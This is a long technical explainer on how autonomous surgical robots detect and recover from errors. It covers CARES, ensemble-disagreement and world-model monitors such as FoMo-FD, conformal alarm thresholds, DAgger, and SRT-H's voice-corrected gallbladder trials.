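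The score of 0.746 is hard to interpret because only 62.3% of the windows were classified correctly. For both figures to hold over the same windows, correct alarms must make up about 55% of all windows, so at least that share must have contained an error. Roodabeh and colleagues put the share at about 40% for the whole data set, though the eight test videos may have contained more errors than the rest. If 55% of the test windows contained an error, a constant alarm would have scored 0.71, only slightly less than the detector.

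The system processes a window in about 36 milliseconds, which is fast enough for live use. But in the tests a new window was ready only every 1.2 seconds, so up to 1.2 seconds could pass before the detector processed any part of a new error. Shao and colleagues also describe their method as real-time, at 6.69 milliseconds per frame. Roodabeh and colleagues dispute this, arguing that parts of the method depend on later frames, which do not yet exist during an operation.

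### CARES and the use of a general language model

A *vision-language model* answers written questions about images, and its training on general material may help it recognise surgical errors. Low, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *CARES*, tested whether such a model could find errors without training on labelled errors. They still needed people to mark errors in the test recordings so that they could check the model's answers.

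CARES gives an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL, ten-second clips and detailed instructions drawn from surgical checklists. For each of six types of error, the model analyses the clip from three angles: the timing of the movements, the positions of the instruments, and whether the technique follows accepted practice. Low and colleagues rated each type of error for how hard it is to spot and how much harm it may do, and the total determines whether the model is instructed to reason like a trainee, a qualified surgeon or an expert. Each analysis ends in a yes or no, and a weighted vote, in which timing counts most, gives the result. Low and colleagues tuned the weights and the threshold by trying different values.

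CARES was tested on SAR-RARP50 and on MERP, a new set of recordings from 20 prostate operations. The main measure, *macro F1*, is the average of the separate F1 scores for clips with and without an error. Across the six types of error, CARES's mean macro F1 was 54.3% on SAR-RARP50 and 52.0% on MERP.

*Balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of erroneous and normal clips classified correctly, is easier to interpret because guessing gives 50%. CARES averaged 56.2% and 53.1%. On the simpler task of detecting whether a clip contained any error, it reached 59.1% and 55.9%, while SEDMamba, which was trained on labelled errors, reached 62.2% and 60.3%. Both systems' scores are closer to guessing than to the accuracy a usable alarm would need.

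CARES identifies the type of error and gives written reasons, which a self-correcting robot would need, whereas the other detectors described here only output a score for error or no error. For example, a robot has to release a badly held needle and grasp it again, but it might only need to move the camera if an instrument has left the view. However, ten-second clips make self-correction harder because an alarm does not show whether the error is happening now or ended nine seconds ago.

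Low and colleagues also retrained chain-of-gesture prompting on both sets of prostate recordings. On the yes-or-no question, it scored 50% on each set, no better than guessing. Roodabeh and colleagues had more success with its gesture-matching part on SAR-RARP50, classifying 68% of two-second windows correctly, though with an F1 of only 0.58. Differing clip lengths may explain some of the gap. In both cases, a method that worked moderately well on bench exercises did worse on real operations, even after retraining on them.

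### From marked recordings to a working robot

Dangerous errors are rare in these recordings, although errors in general are common. Dropped needles were very rare in JIGSAWS. In MERP, 14 of the 915 marked errors involved rough handling of tissue, and together they last about 16 seconds in some three hours of video. A network can learn little from so few examples, and testing it on them gives little evidence of how well it detects such errors. On MERP, CARES's balanced accuracy for rough handling of tissue was 49.7%.

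A robot good enough to operate would presumably make fewer errors than the surgeons in JIGSAWS, which would make false alarms a bigger problem. In suturing, with the gesture boundaries supplied, Yasar and Alemzadeh's error networks flagged 76% of the erroneous samples and wrongly flagged 27% of the normal ones. About 69% of the alarms were correct, because nearly half of the samples were erroneous. If only 5% were erroneous, at the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 13% of the alarms would be correct. That is roughly seven false alarms for every true one, too many for a robot to stop at each.

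The labels are uncertain. Yasar and Alemzadeh report 144 erroneous gestures out of 793 in the JIGSAWS suturing recordings, while Hutchinson and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later found 345 out of 750. The difference may not be entirely due to disagreement, because in Yasar and Alemzadeh's own breakdown about half of the training samples come from erroneous gestures, which fits the higher count better. Hutchinson and colleagues used the consensus of their annotators, and in MERP two urologists supervised the marking and a joint review settled disagreements. These procedures give the network a single label to learn, even for gestures that competent people first labelled differently.

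Some labels also combine events that a robot would need to distinguish. Hutchinson and colleagues grouped repeated attempts to push the needle with pushing it off its natural curve, because the two are hard to tell apart on video and often occur together. A repeated attempt may be harmless, and as Shao and colleagues point out, surgeons sometimes repeat a movement on purpose. A detector trained on these labels could well raise an alarm at a programmed retry like STITCH's.

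All the JIGSAWS and prostate recordings show people operating. A robot may fail in ways that people do not, for example by repeating the same near miss because its cables are slightly out of calibration. The main JIGSAWS tests are fairly easy even for detecting human errors, because the detector trains on all but one of each surgeon's attempts and is tested on the one left out. It has therefore already learned from the habits of everyone it is tested on.

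Yasar and Alemzadeh, Li and colleagues, Shao and colleagues, Roodabeh and colleagues, and Low and colleagues all evaluated their systems on recorded data, which for the block task came from a simulator. None of them connected a detector to a robot that acted on its alarms, so it is unknown how often an alarm would have led to a successful correction. The delays suggest that some errors would be over before the alarm. STAR's needle takes half a second to fire, while Yasar and Alemzadeh's alarm for a badly pushed needle came an average of 2.6 seconds into the gesture.

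The error labels also cover only suturing and needle passing. None describes a clip applier reaching for two tubes at once, as SRT-H's did. A detector might flag such a movement if it resembled a labelled error, but nothing in its training makes that likely. More labels would help with errors that someone has already seen. To detect other errors, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, train a monitor only on successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure.

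## Detecting departures from normal execution

A monitor trained only on successful runs raises an alarm when the robot's behaviour no longer resembles them. Successful runs are easier to collect, since imitation learning needs them anyway, whereas failures take too many forms to collect easily. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a single policy failed at putting a square onto a peg: it dropped the square early in some runs and late in others, left it tilted in different ways, and sometimes never picked it up. The paper also describes a group whose robot gathered failures by resetting and repeating its task about 2,000 times in roughly two hours, which could not be done in patients.

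Such a monitor uses unfamiliarity as a proxy for error, so it may flag a harmless change in lighting and miss a smoothly executed wrong cut.

### Disagreement between copies of a policy

A neural network produces a movement even for a scene unlike anything in its training, and the movement alone doesn't show that the scene was unfamiliar. One way to detect unfamiliar scenes is to use an *ensemble*, a group of copies of the network trained on the same data from different random starting values. Training pushes the copies towards similar outputs on familiar scenes, but nothing has made them agree on unfamiliar ones, so their outputs there tend to scatter.

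In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) tested whether uncertainty estimated from five copies of DeformerNet could reveal failures early. DeformerNet is a network that guides a gripper to pull soft tissue into a desired shape. It takes the tissue's current shape from a depth camera, the desired shape and the point where the gripper holds the tissue, and outputs a gripper movement. The team trained the copies on 11,566 simulated manipulations of a soft box.

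The robot carries out the average of the five proposed movements. If copy *i* proposes the change of position *p*ᵢ and the average is *p̄*, the disagreement among *N* copies is

*V* = (1/*N*) Σ ‖*p*ᵢ − *p̄*‖².

Suppose, for example, that the copies output tissue lifts of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 mm. The average is 10 mm and *V* is 0.4. If they output 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 mm, the average is still 10 mm but *V* is 32. The robot would make the same movement in both cases, but there is much less reason to trust it in the second. Thompson and colleagues measured disagreement about rotation similarly, using angles.

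In 30 trials on chicken muscle outside the body, the amount of disagreement was a poor sign of trouble, because successful and failed trials had similar values. The *change* in disagreement over the first step separated them much better, because the copies usually moved towards agreement more sharply in successful trials. Thompson and colleagues therefore set the alarm to go off when the disagreement fell by too little. They trained the networks without examples of failure, but chose the alarm limits from these 30 trials, which included failures.

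The robot then attempted 20 new trials on chicken and 20 on beef, with the same limits. Without help, it failed in 21 of the 40.

| Alarm based on | Failures detected | False alarms | Trials the robot finished successfully without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 of 21 | 4 of 19 | 15 of 40 |
| Rotation | 19 of 21 | 8 of 19 | 11 of 40 |
| Either | 20 of 21 | 9 of 19 | 10 of 40 |

After an alarm, a person took over and finished the task. With the position alarm, the robot and the person together succeeded in 38 of 40 trials, which Thompson and colleagues report as a system success rate of 95%. But a person finished 23 of those trials, and a robot that asked for help every time could have scored 100%. The false alarms matter as much as the success rate because they show how much useful work the monitor prevented.

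The limits carried over well from chicken to beef, where the position alarm caught nine of ten failures and gave one false alarm. They worked less well on a task with two arms, one of them steered by a person, where the position alarm went off in seven of ten trials though only one required help. The rotation alarm went off once, correctly, but a single failure is little evidence of its reliability. A follow-up, *Agreement Volatility* (Thompson, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), replaces the measure with a new one and reports 10% less reliance on human help than with a monitor based on variance alone.

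An alarm after the first step can prevent most of a bad movement, but a check made only then cannot detect tissue that slips out of the gripper later.

In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement among four copies of a *diffusion policy* throughout the task, though only in a simulator. A diffusion policy is a network that starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into a movement. They recorded how much the copies disagreed during ordinary runs, then tested whether each new reading was consistent with those records. A badly placed camera raised the alarm throughout. A dropped needle took longer to detect; in the example they show, it fell at step 8 and the alarm came at step 30. They suggest that the practice pad or the instrument hid most of the needle, so the image changed little when it fell.

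Moving the pad before the needle went in often raised no alarm. None was needed, because the training runs had included many pad positions and the policy followed the pad to its new place.

Copies can also disagree when nothing is wrong. If people steered left around an obstacle in some demonstrations and right in others, one copy may predict a move to the left and another a move to the right, and either would work. Empleo and colleagues discuss how this makes it hard to decide how much disagreement is normal. It could also make the robot's movements worse, because their robot executes the average of the predictions, which here may lead straight into the obstacle.

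Agreement between the copies can also mislead, and that is probably more dangerous. The copies share their training data, so they may all output the same wrong movement. They may also agree on the right movement while the robot fails to carry it out, because a cable is slack or the jaws have lost their grip. Huang and colleagues argue that a monitor therefore has to check what happened after the command.

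### A model of how the scene should change

A *world model* is a network that predicts what a robot's cameras will record after a given movement. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) used one to monitor robots during non-surgical tasks. In one task, a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. When they reduced the block's friction, a single image could still look normal, but the block responded differently to the same push. Their world model predicts a range of possible next scenes, and they treated a wide range as a sign that something was wrong. The range was generally wider in the runs with reduced friction.

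A wide range means that the model's prediction is uncertain, which does not necessarily mean it is wrong. Ward and colleagues tested a second score, the difference between the predicted and actual scenes. Huang and colleagues' monitor, FoMo-FD (Flow-Matching World Model for Failure Detection), also uses the actual scene but scores it differently.

FoMo-FD first compresses each camera image. DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, describes the content of each patch of the image in numbers called *features*. A second network reduces these to a 16 × 16 grid with eight numbers in each cell, or 2,048 numbers in all, compared with about 150,000 in the original image (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each). This compression can discard detail as long as normal and abnormal changes remain distinguishable, because the monitor does not need to produce realistic images of the operation.

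The world model then receives four successive compressed images and the next four movements that the policy commands. From these it learns to predict the compressed image after the fourth movement. Huang and colleagues' real robot takes ten steps per second, so the model predicts 0.4 seconds ahead. It learns from the same expert demonstrations as the policy.

Several outcomes may be normal after the same command, because tissue does not stretch identically every time. The model therefore has to learn a range of outcomes, which it does by *flow matching*. In training, the program takes the compressed image that really followed, *x*₁, and a set of random numbers, *x*₀, and mixes them:

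*x*_τ = (1 − τ)*x*₀ + τ*x*₁.

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the real result. The network receives the mixture, τ, the earlier images and the commands, and learns to output the direction from noise to result, *x*₁ − *x*₀. Once trained, it can start from fresh noise and follow these directions to a plausible next scene.

To score a movement, FoMo-FD runs the process in reverse. It starts with the compressed image that the camera actually recorded and follows the directions back to τ = 0, where it arrives at a set of numbers ε. If the scene changed as it normally does after those commands, ε should resemble the random noise used in training. After an abnormal change, ε tends to lie further out. With σ as the spread of the training noise, the score is

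*r* = ‖ε/σ‖².

An invented example with a single number in place of 2,048 shows how this works. The robot pulls a needle, which in successful runs moves 4 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. If σ is 1, reversing the flow means subtracting 4 and dividing by 0.5. A needle that moves 4.2 mm scores 0.4², or 0.16. A needle that moves only 1 mm, because the jaws have slipped, scores (−6)², or 36. If successful pulls had varied more, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the same 1 mm would have scored only 2.25. The difference between prediction and result is 3 mm in both cases, so a monitor that used only this difference could not distinguish a suspicious result from ordinary variation.

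### The alarm threshold and its guarantee

FoMo-FD sets its alarm threshold by *conformal calibration*, a statistical method that uses only successful runs. The robot first performs *N* of them, and the monitor notes the highest score in each. Arranged from lowest to highest, these peaks are *s*₍₁₎ to *s*₍*N*₎. If α is the target for the false alarm rate, the threshold is

λ = *s*₍*k*₎, where *k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

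and the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Huang and colleagues used 19 successful runs for each task and a target of 5%. That gives *k* = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest peak among the 19 runs.

This limits false alarms to 5% because the peak of a new successful run, if the run comes from the same conditions as the other 19, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The new run raises an alarm only if its peak ranks first, which has a 1 in 20 chance. A 5% target needs at least 19 successful runs, because with 18 the formula would select the 19th peak, which does not exist. A 1% target would need at least 99.

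The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the robot might have produced, and some sets give a threshold that is too low. If all 19 peaks miss the top tenth of the possible scores, the true false alarm rate exceeds 10%. The chance of this is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

The guarantee also requires calibration runs and later runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. Successive images within a run are not exchangeable, since each depends on the one before. Taking one peak per run avoids that problem. Ward and colleagues, who calibrate their monitor in much the same way, warn that it does not help when conditions drift, for example through worn hardware, a different operator or a changed environment. Twenty runs on one practice model may well be exchangeable, but there is less reason to expect this of gallbladder operations on twenty patients,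 because each new patient is a changed environment.

Even a valid 5% limit on false alarms applies only to one run of one task. Over 20 independent tasks, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 64%.

The guarantee does not cover missed failures, because no failed runs enter the calculation. A monitor that gave every scene the same score would never exceed its threshold, so it would stay within the false alarm limit while missing every failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a guarantee about detection would require both successful and failed runs for calibration. This kind of monitor is meant to work without failed runs, so experimenters can only measure its detection rate on whatever failures they have available, not guarantee it.

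Xu and colleagues use a threshold that changes during the run, so the same score can raise an alarm at one stage but not at another. Huang and colleagues kept one threshold for the whole run because surgical tasks do not follow a fixed timetable, and one robot may be grasping while another is still approaching. With a single threshold, the most variable stage of a normal run sets the limit for all the others, so a moderate disturbance during a calm stage may go undetected. Huang and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to progress through the task in future.

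### FoMo-FD on four tasks

Huang and colleagues tested FoMo-FD on two simulated tasks (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two real ones (pulling back tissue and inserting a small tube called a shunt). The real tasks used synthetic tissue and a da Vinci Research Kit. A separate policy, trained by imitation learning, controlled the robot in each task.

The test covered 20 types of failure. In some, the robot lost its grip or never secured it. In others, the object started in an unfamiliar place, or the robot failed to line it up with its target. The experimenters also made objects slip, kept tissue from moving, covered the view with blood, froze the camera image, and made the robot's movement differ from the command. They recorded 20 failed runs for each type tested in simulation and ten for each type tested on the real robot, or 320 in total. They used 80 successful runs,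 20 per task, to measure false alarms.

With a camera on the robot's wrist, FoMo-FD detected 95.6% of the failures and raised a false alarm in 2.5% of the successful runs. With a fixed camera that viewed the whole workspace, it detected 46.2% of the failures. These figures are from the revised paper. The detailed counts below are from the version first submitted, which reported 96.6% detection and 1.3% false alarms for the wrist camera.

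The overall figure combines natural failures, in which the policy went wrong by itself, with failures that the experimenters induced. Using the wrist camera, the monitor caught 87.8% of the natural failures and 98.7% of the induced ones. Together with the overall rate, these percentages are consistent with 79 of 90 natural failures and 227 of 230 induced ones, so the monitor missed about one in eight natural failures and one in 77 induced ones. Induced failures may be easier to detect because experimenters tend to choose failures that they can recognise and repeat. A robot in use would presumably meet a different mixture, and 87.8% is the better guide to how often the monitor would catch the policy's own mistakes.

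The average delay from the start of a failure to the alarm was 0.98 seconds. This is fast enough to stop a robot that is carrying a badly held needle across the workspace, but too slow for STAR's half-second needle stroke and probably for scissors that have already begun to close. Some alarms took longer than the average, which also excludes missed failures.

All these results come from recorded runs. FoMo-FD can process about 14 windows per second on a powerful desktop computer, more than the ten per second that the real robot needs, so live use looks feasible. In the submitted version, a failed run counted as detected if the score crossed the threshold at any point, so an early false alarm would count as a detection if the run later failed for another reason.

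### Why the wrist camera did better

The wrist camera's advantage depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Setting | Detected, wrist camera | Detected, fixed camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a needle | Simulation | 116 of 120 | 57 of 120 |
| Placing a ring over a post | Simulation | 115 of 120 | 26 of 120 |
| Pulling back tissue | Real robot | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Inserting a shunt | Real robot | 38 of 40 | 26 of 40 |

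FoMo-FD missed all 20 dropped rings with the fixed camera but caught 19 of the 20 with the wrist camera. A dropped ring covers only a few pixels of a wide view. With the fixed camera, FoMo-FD caught 26 failures in the ring task, and in 20 of those blood covered the view. When the robot pulled back tissue instead, failures changed a large part of the scene and both cameras recorded them.

The fixed camera also raised more false alarms, eight in 80 successful runs compared with one for the wrist camera. Six of the eight came from the 20 successful shunt insertions. If those runs had been exchangeable with the 19 calibration runs, the probability of six or more false alarms would have been about 1%. Two cameras and four tasks gave eight chances for such a result, so it may be bad luck, but conditions may also have changed after calibration.

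An obvious next step is to use both cameras and stop if either raises an alarm. That could catch the occasional failure that appears in only one camera, such as a frozen image. It would also raise the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 5% to 10%, unless each camera had a stricter threshold, which would require more calibration runs.

SRT-H also uses cameras on the instruments' wrists, but surgeons in ordinary keyhole surgery see through an endoscope. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that clinical use may require other camera positions. An endoscope can move closer than their fixed camera, and an instrument or a fold of tissue can block its view, so neither of their detection rates transfers directly to keyhole surgery.

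### Comparison with other monitors

Huang and colleagues gave several other monitors the same compressed images and the same kind of threshold. One of them, logpZO from Xu and colleagues, also turns a scene back into noise and measures how far out the noise lies, but its score depends only on the current scene, not on what the robot has just done. Another, *random network distillation* (RND), uses a fixed network with random settings and trains a second network to imitate its outputs on normal data. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar data, so a large mismatch raises the alarm. A third monitor uses FoMo-FD's world model but scores the plain difference between the predicted and actual scene.

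| Monitor | Detection, wrist | False alarms, wrist | Detection, fixed | False alarms, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | 96.6% | 1.3% | 45.9% | 10.0% |
| Same world model, prediction error | 52.2% | 7.5% | 16.9% | 3.8% |
| logpZO | 45.3% | 3.8% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| RND | 42.8% | 1.3% | 37.8% | 0.0% |

The gap for the wrist camera is too large to be due to chance. The result for the fixed camera is less clear, because FoMo-FD detected more failures but also raised eight false alarms, while logpZO and RND raised none. A higher threshold might have eliminated FoMo-FD's advantage.

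When a simulated needle slipped, FoMo-FD detected all 20 cases from its wrist camera, while logpZO detected none and RND two. A slightly displaced needle looks ordinary, and only its movement is wrong. But the prediction-error monitor, which also takes movement into account, detected only three cases. Having a world model was evidently not enough, and FoMo-FD's advantage also depended heavily on how it scored the model's errors.

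Huang and colleagues also tested FoMo-FD without any information about the commanded movements. It still detected 87.2% of the failures with the wrist camera, about nine percentage points fewer than with the commands. Detection fell much further, to 42.2%, when the model predicted only one step ahead, probably because an abnormal movement has hardly begun to show after a tenth of a second. They chose the four-step version after comparing the alternatives on the same runs that they used for the main results, so those results may be slightly too good.

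The comparison also puts the rival methods at a slight disadvantage, as they might have done better in their complete forms. Xu and colleagues designed logpZO to work with a threshold that changes over time, and the version of RND tested here is only the image-based half of a method that also monitors the policy's proposed movements.

The revised comparison adds a monitor that uses a vision-language model and is patterned on Sentinel, a two-part system described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. One part of Sentinel measures whether the policy's planned movements change erratically from moment to moment. The other uses a vision-language model to judge from images whether the robot is making progress with its task. This second part is meant to detect when a robot moves consistently and confidently without achieving anything.

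FoMo-FD is poorly suited to detecting that kind of failure. If the robot is commanded to hold still and does, the scene changes exactly as expected. A clip applier that closes on the wrong tube may also produce images much like those from a correct run. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not cover task progress or whether a procedure is correct, and they propose combining it with a monitor that does. Results from CARES, which was tested on real operations, suggest that general vision-language models are still far from ready for that role.

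### From an alarm to a correction

Huang and colleagues name three main limits of their study: the data came from one operator, they did no ex vivo or in vivo tests, and the robot did not attempt to recover after an alarm. A monitor trained on one person's habits could flag a good approach as a departure if, for example, another surgeon approached the needle from a different side. Recordings from more people would help, but they would also widen the range of normal scores, and the monitor might then miss more failures.

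FoMo-FD outputs a single number for each camera, which does not distinguish a dropped ring from a frozen image, so the robot would need a separate diagnosis to recover. The monitor would also need to keep running during the recovery, which may score as abnormal if the demonstrations contain only smooth, successful runs. Including recoveries in the demonstrations would make them score as normal and give the policy examples to imitate.

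## How a robot taught by demonstration corrects itself in gallbladder surgery

A policy trained by imitation learning copies what people did in the situations they were in. Skilled demonstrators mostly bring the clip applier to the tube at the right height and find the tube where they expected it. If the trained policy drifts 2 mm to one side, further than any demonstrator did, the camera images differ slightly from everything in its training, so its next movement is less reliable. A wrong movement takes it further from the demonstrations and makes the following movement likely to be worse, a problem engineers call *compounding error*.

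The jaw drill with feedback control does not have this problem, because its rule of removing half the offset works as well at 1.5 mm as at 0.5 mm. A learned policy has no such rule, so it can be relied on to recover only from positions where its training data included a recovery.

### How fast errors can grow

A short calculation gives the worst case. Suppose that a task takes *T* movements, and that in situations like those in the demonstrations the policy makes a wrong movement with probability ε. The chance that the first wrong movement is movement number *t* is at most ε. At worst, every later movement is wrong as well, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 wrong movements in all. Adding this up over every possible *t*, the expected number of wrong movements is at most

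ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2.

With ε at 0.1%, a task of 100 movements would include about 5 wrong ones, and a task of 200 would include about 20, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of wrong movements. If each error affected only a single movement, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this kind in 2010, usually quoted as growing with *T*²ε. Real policies often do better, since an applier that is 2 mm off may still close on the tube, but ordinary demonstrations alone cannot guarantee that they will.

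In 2011 Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, published a remedy called *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers train a policy on ordinary demonstrations, let it run, and record the situations it gets into. An expert then labels each situation with the correct movement. The engineers add these examples to the existing data, retrain the policy on all of it, and repeat. After a few rounds, the data includes the policy's own mistakes and how to recover from them.

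Let ε now be the error rate in the situations that the policy actually reaches, and suppose that an expert could recover from any single error with at most *u* extra movements. The expected number of extra movements is then roughly *uT*ε, which grows only in proportion to the task's length, *T*. If *u* is 5, the examples above give 0.5 extra movements for a task of 100 movements and 1 for a task of 200.

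How much this helps depends on *u*, which may be a few movements after a missed grasp. After an irreversible action such as a wrong cut, *u* is as long as the rest of the operation, and the total error can again grow with the square of the operation's length.

DAgger is also awkward to use in surgery. A partly trained policy has to make its mistakes on tissue, and the expert has to work out the correct movement of two instruments for each image without controlling them. Kim and colleagues avoided much of this in SRT-H by having people first make the mistakes themselves on purpose, and later correct the robot verbally as it ran.

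### Demonstrations that begin with a mistake

For an ordinary demonstration, a person at the console carried out a task properly from start to finish. For a recovery demonstration, the same person deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for instance by misaligning the grippers or missing a grasp, then showed how to correct the error and complete the task.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team collected this data at Johns Hopkins on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. The two demonstrators were research assistants trained by a surgical resident. ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans* describes the robot as learning from surgeons, which is not quite right.

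| | Ordinary demonstrations | Recovery demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 13,188 | 5,155 |
| Total time | 14.7 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Average length | 4.0 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Share from the main demonstrator | 93% | 95% |

Sources differ on the size of the training set. Kim and colleagues give approximately 18,000 demonstrations on their project page, consistent with the 18,343 in the table. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives roughly 16,000 demonstrations and 17 hours, and *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) gives 16,506 and about 18 hours. Leaving out the recoveries would not explain the smaller figures, because it would reduce the total to 13,188. Perhaps the team trained the policy on part of the data and later released all of it. Some early recordings have a wrist camera at the wrong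 distance or angle, which would be a reason to leave them out, but this is a guess.

The demonstrators recorded this many demonstrations on only 34 organs by repeating each task many times on the same tissue. For clipping, they used clips with a disabled latch, which closed on the tube without locking. For cutting, they placed the scissors around the tube and stopped before closing the blades. They used a working clip or made a real cut only on the last repetition.

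Simulating most of the cuts greatly reduced the number of pigs needed, but it left few examples of real cutting, the most dangerous movement. Each of the 34 gallbladders has two tubes to cut, so the full set of demonstrations contains at most 68 real cuts. For the other cutting demonstrations, Hansen and colleagues edited the recorded jaw angle so that the scissors appeared to close smoothly. The policy therefore had many examples of where to place the blades, but very few images of a tube being cut.

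The recovery demonstrations are limited in a similar way. They cover grasping, clipping and cutting, and each starts with intact tissue and an instrument in an unusual place, such as a clip applier too far forward or off to one side. A person can stage a misplaced instrument thousands of times, but tearing the gallbladder or cutting a duct in the wrong place would use up the organ. SRT-H therefore learned from these recordings how to recover from bad positions, but not what to do about an injury.

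Staged mistakes also depend on the demonstrators' guesses about how the robot will go wrong. FoMo-FD missed a larger share of the failures that its policies produced on their own than of the induced ones. SRT-H might show a similar gap, particularly because one person supplied 94% of the demonstrations.

### Corrections in words

The second source of corrections was closer to DAgger. A supervisor watched the robot work and corrected it aloud when it went wrong. According to Awesome Capital's *How a Robot Performed Surgery Without Human Assistance* (2025), which reproduces a Medscape article, the robot at first needed spoken instructions such as "move right arm to the right", but learned from them and could later work without them. These examples came from mistakes the policy had actually made, and they took little effort to produce because the supervisor only had to name a direction, which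 another part of the system could already turn into a movement.

heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* has experienced surgeons instructing the robot by voice during the operation. That fits the training phase better than the final trial, which Kim and colleagues report as "without human intervention".

SRT-H can use words in this way because it consists of two neural networks. The *high-level policy* decides what should happen next and the *low-level policy* moves the instruments. Every three seconds, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level policy takes the five most recent images from the endoscope and produces three outputs:

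- a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube"
- a corrective instruction, chosen from 18 types of movement
- a *correction flag*, which is either true or false

The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is true and the task instruction if it is false. It never receives both at once, so a task instruction such as "clip the tube" cannot conflict with a corrective one such as "move back".

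The low-level policy combines its instruction with images from the endoscope and from a small camera on each instrument, then plans about two seconds of movement. It carries out roughly 30 time steps of this plan when grasping and 20 when clipping or cutting, then plans again from new images. If a time step lasts a thirtieth of a second, as in the training recordings, the policy replans about every second when grasping and every 0.7 seconds when clipping or cutting.

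The flag is a form of error detection learned from labelled examples. Kim and colleagues kept the ordinary and recovery demonstrations in separate folders and set the flag according to the folder, so nobody had to mark errors one by one in long videos, which the JIGSAWS annotators did. This may make the flag less precise. If it stays true for a whole recording, it is still true at the end, when the applier is already back in a good position.

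The policy commands movements relative to the robot's current position. The da Vinci's cables and joints make its readings of its own position inaccurate, but *Surgical Robot Transformer*, the 2024 paper on the system's predecessor, reports that the robot's relative motion is more consistent. If the reading is 5 mm too far to the left and the policy commands the robot to go to a fixed point, it ends up 5 mm from that point. If the policy instead commands it to move 10 mm from its current position, the offset is the same before and after the movement and largely cancels. Relative movement also suits corrections such as "a little closer to me", which are already relative.

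### A missed clip, second by second

This example shows how the loop would handle an overshoot like the one in the SRT-H video. It uses the system's reported intervals, but the moment of the miss and the recovery time are invented.

| Time | High-level policy | Low-level policy and instruments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Task instruction: clip the left tube. Flag: false | The applier advances, and the policy plans again every 0.7 s |
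| 2 s | No new decision yet | The applier passes the tube and misses it |
| 3 s | Corrective instruction: move the applier back. Flag: true | The policy stops working on the task and backs the applier away |
| 6 s | Task instruction: clip the left tube. Flag: false | The applier approaches again from a better position |
| 8 s | No new decision yet | The clip closes on the tube |
| 9 s | Task instruction: go back for another clip. Flag: false | The applier returns to its starting position |

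In this example, the correction begins one second after the miss. The delay could have been almost three seconds if the miss had happened just after a decision, and it averages 1.5 seconds for errors at random moments. In the meantime, the low-level policy can make small adjustments because it receives new images more often, but its instruction is still to clip the tube.

The ordinary demonstrations last four seconds on average, so at the demonstrators' pace, a high-level policy that decides every three seconds would make only one or two decisions per task. This does not matter much for an applier in empty space, but scissors around the wrong tube could close before the next decision. It would help to hold the blades open until the high-level policy had made a new decision with them in place.

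*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* also reports that SRT-H predicted the next task with 97% accuracy, the correction flag with 95% and the corrective instruction with 70%. Recoveries make up about 32% of the recorded time in the full data set, so on data with the same mixture, a policy that never raised the flag would be right about 68% of the time. SRT-H did much better, but the 95% figure does not separate missed errors from false alarms, which have very different consequences.

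Small error rates add up because the robot makes decisions so often. A five-minute run would involve 100 high-level decisions, one every three seconds, so at 95% accuracy about five of the correction flags would be wrong. A needless correction wastes three seconds moving an instrument, while a missed error leaves the robot continuing the task from a bad position for another three seconds.

Picking the right movement 70% of the time is far better than guessing among 18 types, which would be right less than 6% of the time. The robot also gets more than one try, which may help explain how it finished every operation at that accuracy. If each decision has a 95% chance of catching an error and then a 70% chance of picking the right movement, one decision is enough in about 67% of cases. Three would be enough in about 96%, taking up to nine seconds, if successive decisions were independent. They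 probably are not, because a view that led the policy to a wrong choice once may well do so again. A wrong correction does change the view, though, which may help the next decision as long as the movement does no harm.

An error unlike any in the recovery demonstrations may not raise the flag. The team is exploring ways to estimate the robot's uncertainty, according to ZME Science. These estimates could catch some of the errors that the flag misses, though uncertainty-based monitors raise false alarms of their own.

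### The trial on eight gallbladders

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H outside the body on eight pig gallbladders that had not appeared in its training. It worked on the two tubes that surgeons have to close and cut: the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and the cystic artery, which supplies it with blood.

The 17 tasks that Hansen and colleagues list are one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to a standard starting position. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls it to spread the tubes apart. It places two clips near the bottom of the left tube and one near the top, then cuts the tube. It does the same to the right tube. It returns to the starting position after each clip and each cut.

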